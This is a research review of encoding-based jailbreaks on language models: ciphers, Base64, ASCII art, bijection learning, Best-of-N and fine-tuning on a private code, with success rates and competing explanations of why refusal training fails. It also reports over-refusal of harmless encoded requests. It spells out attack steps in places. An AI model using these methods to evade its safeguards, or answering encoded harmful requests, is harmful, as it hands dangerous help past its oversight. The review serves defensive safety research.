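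A rarer language did not necessarily make an attack more dangerous, because the model still had to understand the request. GPT-4 seldom refused in Hmong, but it seldom gave a usable answer either, and it often just identified the language or translated the request. Some replies misunderstood the question, for example by mistaking a computer script for the script of a play. GPT-4 understood Zulu well enough to help and often failed to refuse. Chu and colleagues also found that success depended on the model's ability. Zulu prompts succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4 and 79% on GPT-3.5, but no more than 21% on any of the other six models.

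Yong and colleagues did not test whether the errors came from the machine translation or from GPT-4. They point out that roughly 1.2 billion people speak languages of this kind. Unlike with Morse code, a developer could hardly block Zulu without inconveniencing many users.

### Pictures made of letters, and reversed text

ASCII art draws a shape with ordinary keyboard characters. This is the word "HI":

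```
#   #  #####
#   #    #
#####    #
#   #    #
#   #  #####
```

A person sees two letters at once, but a language model receives the five lines one after another, so pieces of the I separate the strokes of the H in its input. To read the word, the model has to identify which characters line up vertically.

In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) first measured how well models recognize characters drawn as ASCII art. On 8,424 single letters and digits in 234 fonts, GPT-4 did best, identifying 25% correctly. On strings of two to four characters, it identified 3%.

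ArtPrompt replaces the word most likely to cause a refusal with an ASCII-art drawing of it and leaves the rest of the request in English. The researchers tried it on 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the highest of five harm scores. When the attack could use any font, it succeeded on 78% of requests with GPT-3.5, 76% with Gemini, 52% with Claude 2, 32% with GPT-4 and 20% with Llama 2. The average was 52%, compared with 1% for plain requests and 28% for the best of the other attacks they tried. With only the best font, the average dropped to 36%. The models did not refuse in 84% of replies, a much higher share than the replies that were fully harmful.

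Oddly, models that could barely read ASCII art still answered questions that contained it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the drawing hides the word from the model's safety training, while the rest of the sentence lets the model guess it. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) reply in *The TIP of the Iceberg* that ArtPrompt also guides the model through the decoding in detail. They think the art is unnecessary and that any small task leading the model to the missing word would work.

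To test this, they disguised single words in four harmful requests, using ten methods that included Morse code, Base64, Python code and riddles. All six models tested refused the plain requests every time but answered some disguised versions. The best of the 60 variants of each request succeeded between 67% and 94% of the time on GPT-4o, which overstates what a tester should expect from a disguise chosen in advance. Riddles and Python code tended to do best, while the Caesar cipher and Atbash did worse. The results do show that ArtPrompt's success did not require ASCII art.

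Jiang and colleagues also tested variations of their experiment, but the results leave the mechanism unclear. Stacking the letters vertically, which presumably made them harder to read, cut the average success rate from 52% to 31%, so the attack seems to need some reading ability. But when the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to recognise ASCII characters, raising its accuracy from 10% to 72%, the share of maximally harmful answers fell from 72% to 64%. This drop of four requests out of 50 is consistent with a model refusing more often once it can read the word, but it is too small to establish that.

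There is less evidence about reversed text. *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Sun, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that splits up the request and disguises key words, with reversal as one of several disguises. Reversal played a larger part in the successes against GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than in those against older models. But when the researchers used one disguise for every request, few disguises other than visual ones, such as stray symbols between letters, had a high success rate on any model.

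### Fixed encodings on newer models

Developers seem to have started blocking published attacks within months. Yong and colleagues ran Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and it worked on one of 520 requests. They suspected that OpenAI had added protection against it. Chu and colleagues nevertheless reported a 49% success rate for Base64 on the same version. GPT-4 answered 38% of their questions without any attack, which accounts for much of the difference but probably not all of it. Chu and colleagues also repeated their attacks every two weeks, and most of the obfuscation methods became much less effective on GPT-3.5 when OpenAI updated the model in February 2024.

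Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues retested three of these methods on 14 models between April and June 2025. Their paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, reports average success rates of 46% for Base64, 45% for ASCII art and 52% for split requests. These averages are a poor measure of harm because the researchers counted unclear and unrelated replies as successes. Three of the models could not decode Base64 at all. If every reply from those three was unrelated, they account for 21 of the 46 percentage points for Base64.

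The descriptions of individual models are more useful, although each is based on only ten requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded the Base64 requests and refused them with a warning about the content, which is good evidence that they had read the hidden requests. GPT-4.1 and ChatGPT-4o answered some of them, and Grok 3 answered most. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers to all ten ASCII-art requests, a year after ArtPrompt was published.

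Similarly, *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025) found that SelfCipher still worked moderately well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but not on GPT-4.1. Since SelfCipher encodes nothing, this may mean only that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to resist that style of prompt. GPT-4.1 also failed every ASCII-art test, so its resistance to SelfCipher looks more like a fix for one attack than a general defense.

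Sun and colleagues claim more broadly that recent models recover the hidden intent of an obfuscated prompt while processing it, and then refuse. One of their comparison attacks was a method from *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, which they ran on two public sets of harmful requests, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. The table shows its success rate on some of the models they tested.

| Model | JailbreakBench (100 requests) | HarmBench (200 requests) |
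|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 33.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | not tested |

The zeros for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 fit the claim, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is about as recent and failed on 80% of requests, so the developer evidently matters more than the release date. For Llama and Qwen, the gap between the two columns is so large that something besides the models' safety must have differed between the runs.

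This test may not have involved encoding. Sun and colleagues label the attack only "Cipher", which could include SelfCipher. Four of the six guard classifiers they tried flagged at least 94% of its prompts, which would be surprising if the classifiers could not read the harmful text. If the prompts were in plain English, the zeros show that two models resist SelfCipher, but not whether those models can recover a hidden request.

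A model that decodes a request will not necessarily refuse it. In another experiment with their own attack, Sun and colleagues told models to write out the decoded request before answering. The attack's success rate fell from 86% to 51% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fits their claim. The rate stayed about the same or rose on the DeepSeek models, the Qwen models and most of the GPT models.

An attack can also have a low success rate because the model refuses everything in an unfamiliar format. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by encoding both harmful requests and harmless ones on similar topics with homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look like Latin letters. It tested four small open models that could read them. Their refusal rates are below.

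| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, homoglyphs | Harmless, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while Qwen could still do so fairly well, so a test with only harmful requests would wrongly make Llama look like the safest of the four models. This result depended on the encoding, since Llama refused 59% of harmful and 41% of harmless requests when the researchers used mathematical bold letters instead. They also put the attack's instructions around unencoded text, and on two of the four models these instructions made it harder to distinguish harmful from harmless requests than the unusual characters did. These results are a reason to be cautious about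 the zeros for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, since Sun and colleagues' comparison has no harmless requests in the same format.

Older encodings often fail against small models because the models can't decode them. None of the four models in Zhang and colleagues' study could read Base64. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) had to drop ROT13 from its tests because none of its models could decode it. Two mid-sized Qwen2.5 models could read Base64, and about a fifth of their answers to Base64 requests passed a fairly low threshold for harmfulness.

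Attacks that combine techniques get the strongest results on well-protected models. Sun and colleagues' own attack hides key words, moves them away from the main request, and surrounds the request with an urgent story. It succeeded on 50% of the JailbreakBench requests with GPT-5-mini and 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the story, the rate on GPT-5-mini fell to 12%.

People who look for flaws in current systems also still use old encodings as components of their attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) lists 28 jailbreaks, several of which came from bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. At least eight use an encoding, including Wei and colleagues' plain Base64, a cipher in Norse runes, and one that turns letters into animal names. Five of the eight combine the encoding with something else, such as a persona or a disguised answer.

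## Codes taught in the prompt and codes generated automatically

There are a limited number of well-known fixed encodings, so a developer could in principle train a model to refuse harmful requests in each of them. In 2023, attackers seemed restricted to these encodings, because GPT-4 had failed to learn randomly scrambled alphabets from examples, and *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* concluded that models understand letter ciphers mainly because they have seen them in pretraining.

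The limit mattered because the alphabet has 26! possible orders, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so an attacker who could teach a model any one of them would never run out of codes. In 2024 two research groups found ways to do this, one by training the model and the other by using only a prompt.

### Fine-tuning on a private code

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used early access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-4 a random letter cipher. Part of their training data was harmless text that taught the cipher. The rest was harmful requests and answers written only in the cipher, which looked like random letters to anyone inspecting the data. The resulting model followed 99% of encoded harmful requests but still refused harmful requests written in plain English, so it would have passed an ordinary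 safety test.

This experiment showed that GPT-4 could learn a random cipher. It provides less evidence about refusal training, because the researchers had trained the model to comply whenever it saw the code. The attack also needs a service that the provider controls and can monitor. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) later used the model's internal activity to detect such attacks with over 99% accuracy, including attacks with ciphers the detector had not been trained on.

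### Bijection learning

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, taught models random codes without any fine-tuning. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping. Each letter gets its own replacement and no two letters share one, so the code can always be reversed. The method has four steps:

1. A program draws a random mapping from letters to other letters, numbers or tokens.
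2. The prompt states the mapping and shows ten passages of ordinary text in both English and the code.
3. The tester adds the real request, written in the code.
4. A program turns the model's encoded reply back into English, and a small model corrects the spelling slips.

The researchers checked that the correcting step added no content of its own. A full prompt is 25,000 to 50,000 tokens long, mostly examples, so the attack works only on models that accept very long inputs.

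Two numbers set how hard a code is to learn. Dispersion is the number of letters in the alphabet that do not stand for themselves, from 0 (plain English) to 26. Encoding length is the number of characters in each replacement. Here is "bread" under six made-up mappings:

| Dispersion | Encoding length | Mapping | "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | every letter stands for itself | bread |
| 2 | 1 | a and e change places | braed |
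| 26 | 1 | a different letter for every letter | qmxtk |
| 2 | 2 | r becomes 52, a becomes 17 | b 52 e 17 d |
| 26 | 2 | a two-digit number for every letter | 38 52 64 17 90 |
| 26 | 4 | a four-digit number for every letter | 3816 5207 6429 1773 9048 |

Even easy codes are plentiful. There are about 23 billion ways to rearrange the alphabet so that exactly eight letters move.

Huang and colleagues ran the attack on the 320 requests in HarmBench's test set. They drew a new mapping for each try and counted a request as answered if any try worked. For comparison, they tested 11 older encodings, including Base64, ROT13 and Morse code, and counted a request as answered if any of the 11 worked.

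| Model | Bijection learning, one try (average) | Bijection learning, all tries | Number of tries | 11 older encodings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 86.3% | 20 | 20.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30.8% | 82.1% | 20 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7% | 78.1% | 20 | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.9% | 64.1% | 36 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.7% | 59.1% | 40 | 28.1% |

A model flagged harmful answers, and people then kept only those that were practical, specific and correct. This human review lowered the attack success rate from 82% to 64% on GPT-4o mini, but only from 90% to 86% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

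The comparison with older encodings favored bijection learning, which had 20 to 40 tries per request and a code difficulty tuned to each model, while the pool of older encodings had 11 tries. A single try with a random code beat the whole pool only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, it scored 10% against the pool's 28%. On most of these models, then, bijection learning's advantage came from the attacker's ability to keep generating new codes.

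When the researchers picked one mapping that seemed to do well and used it for every request, it still worked on 51% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blocking that mapping would have helped a developer little, because the average mapping worked on 47%.

It is not clear why random codes worked in 2024 when they had failed the year before. The models were newer, but the examples were also much longer, and the most successful codes changed only 8 to 16 letters. Testing the 2023 model with the 2024 prompt would help separate these causes.

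### Success rises and then falls as the code gets harder

Huang and colleagues tested how a code's difficulty affects the attack by varying its dispersion, the number of letters it changes. They used 35 requests, with six tries each, on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. When the code changed few letters, the models read the requests easily and usually refused. As it changed more letters, the models refused less often and the attack worked more often. Beyond a certain point, the models could no longer handle the code and repeated phrases or wrote nonsense.

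A simple model produces the same shape. An attack succeeds only if the model can use the code and also does not refuse:

P(success) = P(can use the code) × P(no refusal, given that it can)

Suppose a model can use an easy code 95% of the time but refuses 95% of the requests it reads. The attack then succeeds about 5% of the time. With a medium code, the model might use the code 60% of the time and comply with 80% of the requests it reads, which gives 48%. With a very hard code, it might use the code only 5% of the time but comply with every request it reads, which gives 5% again. The peak at medium difficulty needs no explanation beyond the fall in refusals. Huang and colleagues hypothesise that refusals fall because of computational overload, meaning that decoding leaves the model less capacity to recognise harm.

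The position of the peak depends on the model. The most effective codes against Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced 16 letters with two-digit numbers, while those against GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini swapped only eight letters for other letters. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not handle codes that replaced every letter with a four- or five-digit number. On Gemini models, the attack kept improving as the codes got easier, so they did not show the pattern.

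The researchers also argue that more capable models are more vulnerable. In their smaller test, the attack's peak success rate was highest against the most capable model in each family. The full results fit this claim poorly. Claude 3 Opus was jailbroken less often than the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, and GPT-4o less often than GPT-4o mini, even though GPT-4o faced more attempts. A stronger model can learn harder codes, which gives an attacker more codes to choose from, but its developer may also have trained it better to refuse.

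### What repeated tries add

If n independent tries each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1 and n = 20, the formula gives the 88% mentioned earlier. But it badly overestimates the measured rates when p is the average one-try rate from the table. It predicts almost 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 20 tries and 98% for GPT-4o after 40, but the measured rates were 86% and 59%.

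The main reason is that p differs between requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula holds well for each request alone, but that the average success rate over many requests rises more slowly with the number of tries. Suppose half of the requests succeed 20% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average for a single try is still 10%, but after 20 tries it is only 49%, because more tries don't help with the second half. An attacker with one particular request in mind therefore learns little from the average.

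The data behind this analysis came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which used many more repeated attempts. Its program randomly scrambles letters, switches capitals and alters characters in a request, and sends new versions until one works. "How do I bake bread?" might become "hOw Do I bKae BrAed?", which a model can read without a decoding rule. On 159 HarmBench requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% when asked once in plain English, 41% when sent up to 100 altered versions of each, and 78% with up to 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000. Sending the first 100 versions of every request to GPT-4o cost about $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

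No particular misspelling seems to matter. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on GPT-4o. The changes still help, since 500 altered versions succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 copies of the plain request. They appear to work by making the model's answers more varied, so that a rare harmful one turns up sooner. Requests that were hard on one model also tended to be hard on others, which fits the explanation that p varies from request to request.

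Random codes are more effective per try than random spelling changes. Bijection learning reached an 86% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 20 tries, while Best-of-N reached 41% in 100, even though Hughes and colleagues counted any relevant information as a success, including incomplete answers. But Best-of-N is simpler, and an attacker can add it to other methods. Combined with a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, it needed 274 tries instead of about 6,000 to reach 74% on the same model.

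Tries also need to differ from one another. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated an attack that presents the request as computer code to complete. They found that their 100 tries amounted to one, because the prompt was identical each time and they had switched off the randomness in the model's answers. After they turned it back on, a single try worked about half of the time on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 11% for random spelling.

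Testers would like to predict the effect of thousands of tries from a few hundred. Hughes and colleagues found that, for most models, the success rate after N tries roughly follows a power law:

−log(success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model. Estimates from the first 1,000 tries predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the pattern to a few very hard requests, which keep the average from rising quickly. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that it is a true power law, because b drifts as N grows. Biroli's experiments used five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt rather than to its spelling. A slow drift in b matters little when forecasting to ten times as many tries, but it could make much longer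 forecasts inaccurate.

### Programs that choose or write the code

Best-of-N learns nothing from its failures. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCipher*, built a system that does. It disguises only the harmful keywords in a request and leaves the rest in English, using one of 21 existing ciphers. For each combination of target model and type of request, it keeps a table with a score for every cipher. It then picks a cipher that it hasn't yet tried on the request, usually one with a high score, and a judge model grades the reply:

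| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful and specific | +1 |
| On the right subject but too general | +0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 |
| Cipher misread | −1 |

After each reply, the system updates the cipher's score and the scores of ciphers that have had similar results. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. A refusal gets a higher reward than a misreading because it suggests that the model understood the message.

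In four of the 21 ciphers, a language model writes the disguise, for instance as a riddle. For "bread" it might write "I rise before I am baked." Unlike a letter cipher, a riddle has no fixed rule, so the same word can have any number of disguises. Hughes and colleagues describe a program called h4rm3l that instead automates the search for effective combinations of text transformations, over many rounds.

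Chen and colleagues tested their system on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. The prompts surrounded the disguised request with harmless quiz questions, and the last column shows the result without the quiz questions.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 10 tries, no quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 10B | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 60% | 13% |

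On Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of the success depended on the quiz questions, which encode nothing. Reinforcement learning also contributed a fairly small part of the success. On HarmBench, the full system succeeded on 83% of requests with Falcon3 and 78% with InternLM2.5, another open model, while a version that picked untried ciphers at random reached 72% and 71%. Most of the benefit came from a varied set of ciphers and a good prompt around them, both of which an attacker can have without any learning.

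### Random codes on newer models

Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, tested random letter codes on more recent models. The codes swap letters in pairs, so seven pairs give a dispersion of 14. Some prompts gave the whole code at once, while others introduced one pair at a time, with encoded examples after each pair.

| Model | Code introduced | Pairs swapped | Successes |
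|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | all at once | 7 or more | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | pair by pair | 10 or more | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | pair by pair | 3 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | pair by pair | 10 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5, with a known multi-turn jailbreak added | pair by pair | 10 | 5 of 5 |

With only five samples, even five successes are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%. The successes also differ in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave little detail and often broke off mid-answer. The three pairs had also been chosen to disguise the key word in the request. GPT-5.5 usually understood the encoded request and refused it in the same code, though it tended to offer related historical information. The multi-turn jailbreak overcame these refusals, but the answers were less harmful than those from other models.

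This kind of attack on commercial models predates Rivasseau's paper, which presents it as new to the best of the author's knowledge. Huang and colleagues taught random codes to Claude and GPT models through the prompt alone in 2024, and Rivasseau does not cite their work. The paper's new contribution is its evidence about newer models.

The earlier results also cast doubt on Rivasseau's explanation of why nobody found the attack sooner. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 produced mostly gibberish or vague and unrelated text, which Rivasseau takes as a sign that older and smaller models are too weak to be vulnerable. But Huang and colleagues' bijection learning succeeded on 82% of requests with Claude 3 Haiku, a much older small model. They used long examples, tuned the code to each model, corrected the spelling of the replies and allowed 20 tries. The gibberish may therefore be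 due more to how Rivasseau taught the code than to the models' limited ability to learn it.

Rivasseau switched off the models' reasoning in all these tests. With reasoning on, the models first decoded the request into English and drafted their answer in English, and the code alone no longer got past their refusal training. A provider can block this version of the attack by making reasoning compulsory. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model returned an error if a user tried to turn reasoning off. Rivasseau expects it and later Claude models to be mostly safe from the attack, though the paper does not test them. Reasoning may not stop other encoded attacks. Chen and colleagues succeeded on 60% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, but on only 13% without the quiz questions.

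## Why refusal training fails on encoded requests

An encoded harmful request can only work if the model can read the code, but models that can read it often answer requests they have refused in English. Researchers have offered three explanations. The first, mismatched generalisation, is that refusal training has gaps in what it covers. The second, competing objectives, is that refusing conflicts with other behaviour that training rewards. The third, computational overload, is that the effort of decoding makes the model less likely to refuse. More than one of these may be true, but they lead to different predictions about which codes should work and what would stop them.

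### Gaps, conflicts and overload

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining data is far larger and more varied than refusal training data. Wei and colleagues argue that a model therefore learns skills that its refusal training does not cover. GPT-4's refusal training, for example, probably contained nothing as unnatural as Base64. If so, the model was never trained to decline requests in Base64, and it treats them like any other instruction.

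On this account, any input that a model can handle and that refusal training left out should work as a jailbreak, including plain English in an odd arrangement. When Wei and colleagues placed a harmful request among a string of unrelated ones, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer 44% of the time and Claude v1.3 47% of the time. New weaknesses should also appear as models improve. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, but Wei and colleagues guessed in 2023 that GPT-5 might be able to.

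The hypothesis originally held that these inputs lie within the scope of the pretraining data. That fits Maskey and colleagues' conclusion that models decode only encodings that appeared in pretraining, but it does not fit bijection learning, in which a model first sees a random code in the prompt. The hypothesis can cover that case if it includes any skill, even learning a code from examples. But the broader version is harder to refute, because almost any successful jailbreak then counts as a gap in coverage.

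Competing objectives concerns everything else that training rewards. Developers also want a model to follow instructions and to keep writing plausible text. Wei and colleagues point to the objective that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, which in outline is

score = reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text).

The reward reflects which answers people prefer, and β and γ set the weight of the other two terms. Even during safety training, the model therefore scores lower on those terms when it refuses where ordinary text would continue. An attacker can exploit this by writing a prompt that makes a refusal an unlikely continuation.

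Wei and colleagues tested the competing-objectives explanation on unencoded requests. With GPT-4, dictating a cheerful opening to the reply worked on 22% of requests, but dictating just "Hello!" worked on only 6%. Banning the usual refusal phrases worked on 25%, and reversing the ban to encourage apologies worked on none. Cipher prompts often contain similar instructions, such as telling the model to reply only in the code, which a stock refusal in English would disobey. If competing objectives explain most of the failures on encoded requests, the instructions around a code should matter more than the code.

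Huang and colleagues proposed the computational overload explanation in their bijection learning study. They point out that a model answering in a private code has to translate in both directions, compose an answer and judge whether the request is harmful, all with limited computation. If translation uses too much of it, the other tasks suffer. To show this, they gave models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, in codes of varying difficulty. The prompt included ten translation examples and ten correctly answered questions. Every model's score fell steadily as the code changed more letters or used longer replacements. This is good evidence that decoding degrades a model's other abilities, but MMLU does not measure whether a model recognizes harmful requests.

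Rivasseau proposes a variant that depends on the order of training. Developers first teach a model to be helpful and only later teach it to refuse some requests. Rivasseau hypothesizes that an unfamiliar form of communication often has a threshold of difficulty beyond which the model stays helpful but its refusal training no longer works. The hypothesis does not explain why the later training should fail first.

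### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Refusals become rarer as codes get harder, which seems to directly support the overload explanation. In Huang and colleagues' tests, refusals fell to zero, while incoherent replies and replies that only repeated the input became more common.

The rise in gibberish doesn't support any of the three explanations, since it shows only that the model didn't understand the prompt. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale, with 2,100 prompts and five open models. Leetspeak and encoded wrappers cut harmful answers almost to zero but sharply increased failures to understand the prompt. Emoji and invisible characters left understanding largely intact, and whether they made harmful answers more common depended on the model.

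The fall in refusals is more informative, but it has two possible causes. A code that changes more letters is harder to decode, and it also looks less like English. Mismatched generalisation predicts the same fall, because the text moves further from the refusal training data. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need requests that are unfamiliar but easy to read, or familiar but hard to read.

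In Rivasseau's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 began to answer every time at about the seventh pair in the standard list of letter swaps, which is also where the swaps disguised the key word of the test request. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three pairs chosen to hide that word were usually enough to get an answer, even though a code with only three swaps is easy. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the supposed threshold of difficulty may partly be the point at which a telltale word disappears.

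Another of Rivasseau's observations is hard to reconcile with the overload explanation. Answers to requests in easier codes usually came with a warning, such as a note that the information was for educational purposes. Answers to requests in harder codes often had no warning and were longer and more detailed. If decoding were using up the model's capacity, these answers should have been worse. However, this observation is an impression from reading transcripts, and Huang and colleagues' exam scores support the overload explanation.

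A cleaner test comes from Sun and colleagues, who made harmful requests unfamiliar without making them hard. They replaced the key words with placeholders and then said, in plain English, what each placeholder stood for. There was nothing to decode. For each of 100 requests, they compared how likely the model was to begin with a refusal and with an agreement:

D = log P(opening such as "I cannot") − log P(opening such as "Sure").

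D is about 2.1 when a model gives the refusal a probability of 80% and the agreement 10%, and zero when the two are equally likely. In several models, including Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 72B, D was consistently lower for the fragmented requests. Sun and colleagues conclude that refusal depends partly on whether the harmful meaning appears in one piece. However, their printed example also tells the model to begin by agreeing. If the measured prompts did too, that instruction alone would lower D. Even so, looking up two placeholders seems unlikely to overload a model with 72 billion parameters.

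These cases suggest that refusals can fail even when an encoding is not difficult, though difficulty may still contribute in other cases. Codes that replace letters with two-digit numbers require much more work than placeholders, and Huang and colleagues' results do not rule out overload as a cause of failure with those codes.

### Encoded replies and ciphers in name only

In Wei and colleagues' Base64 tests on GPT-4, encoding both the request and the reply worked far better than encoding either one alone. The combination succeeded on 11 of the 32 requests, compared with about five expected if the two changes had worked independently. The sample is small, but the form of the request alone doesn't seem to fully explain the result.

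According to Wei and colleagues, a model's own opening words affect whether it goes on to refuse. A reply that starts with an English apology tends to continue as a refusal, while the first few characters of a Base64 reply do little to make a refusal more likely. Prompts that dictate the reply's opening exploit the same effect, so this explanation involves competing objectives, even though Wei and colleagues present Base64 as their clearest case of mismatched generalisation. The other explanations can also account for the result, since models have probably had little practice at refusing in Base64, and writing in a code is harder than reading it.

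An encoding can have some effect even without competing instructions. When Wei and colleagues sent GPT-4 only the Base64 string, it answered 5 of the 32 requests, compared with one when the requests were in plain English. Claude v1.3 answered one request in Base64 and none in plain English.

SelfCipher prompts announce a cipher but are written in plain English. The attack's success on GPT-4 depended partly on that announcement. Overload from decoding cannot explain the success, because the model has nothing to decode.

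On small open models, announcing that a request is encoded can have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues put such an announcement in front of requests that were not encoded. The table shows how often four models refused harmless requests. It comes from a separate run, so its figures for homoglyphs (lookalike letters) differ by up to three points from those given earlier.

| Model | Plain request | Plain request announced as encoded | Request in homoglyphs, announced as encoded |
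|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% |

One sentence made Llama refuse most harmless requests, even though it could read every word of them. The sentence had no effect on Qwen, whose responses depended only on the characters.

These models refused too often. Mismatched generalisation was originally the claim that a model responds to unfamiliar input without regard to safety, which would lead to too few refusals. It would be more accurate to say that refusal training leaves a model's behaviour undetermined on inputs the training does not cover. Depending on the model and the rest of the prompt, it may answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

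### Writing out the request before answering

Rivasseau's codes were no longer enough on their own once the models could reason in English first. Overload predicts this, because decoding in separate steps frees the model to judge the request afterwards. Mismatched generalisation also predicts it, because the decoded request is ordinary English of the kind refusal training covers.

An experiment could test whether the problem is capacity or training coverage by giving a model more room to work while preventing it from writing the request in English. If refusals returned anyway, that would suggest capacity was the problem, while refusals that returned only when the English text appeared would suggest it was coverage.

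Having a model write out the decoded request does not always make it refuse. When Sun and colleagues required this step, their attack became less effective on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not on the DeepSeek and Qwen models or most of the GPT models. Those models answered the harmful request even after writing it in plain words. Decoding the key words leaves in place the urgent story that surrounds the request in this attack, so competing objectives fits these failures better than the other explanations do.

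Models do not always need visible reasoning to refuse encoded requests. GPT-5.5 usually refused Rivasseau's encoded requests without it, but its refusals were longer and more accommodating than usual. Rivasseau interprets this as a sign that the code had weakened the effect of the model's refusal training without overcoming it.

### Evidence from inside models

A model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it failed to recognise harm or recognised it and answered anyway. Researchers use probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to tell these cases apart. If a probe trained to detect harmful requests in plain English also flags encoded ones, the model must represent both similarly.

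*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless conversations in plain text, then applied it to conversations in five ciphers, including ASCII codes, swapped neighbouring letters and a random alphabet. Llama could not read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC on them was about 60%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on encoded chat logs so that it could read the ciphers, and left the probe unchanged. The probe's AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%, close to the 99.90% it reached on plain text.

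Once the model could read a cipher, its internal activity carried nearly the same signal of harm as it did for English. A similar probe trained only on English conversations scored 99.66% on other languages, almost as well as one trained on all of them. Both results suggest that models still recognise harm in new forms of text but fail to turn that recognition into a refusal. That would be a narrower kind of mismatched generalisation than Wei and colleagues described.

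The evidence against overload is limited. A thousand steps of fine-tuning had presumably made decoding fairly easy for Llama, whereas Huang and colleagues attacked models that were learning a code during the attack. The signal of harm might fade when decoding is difficult. The experiment also tested whether a probe could detect harm, not whether the model refused.

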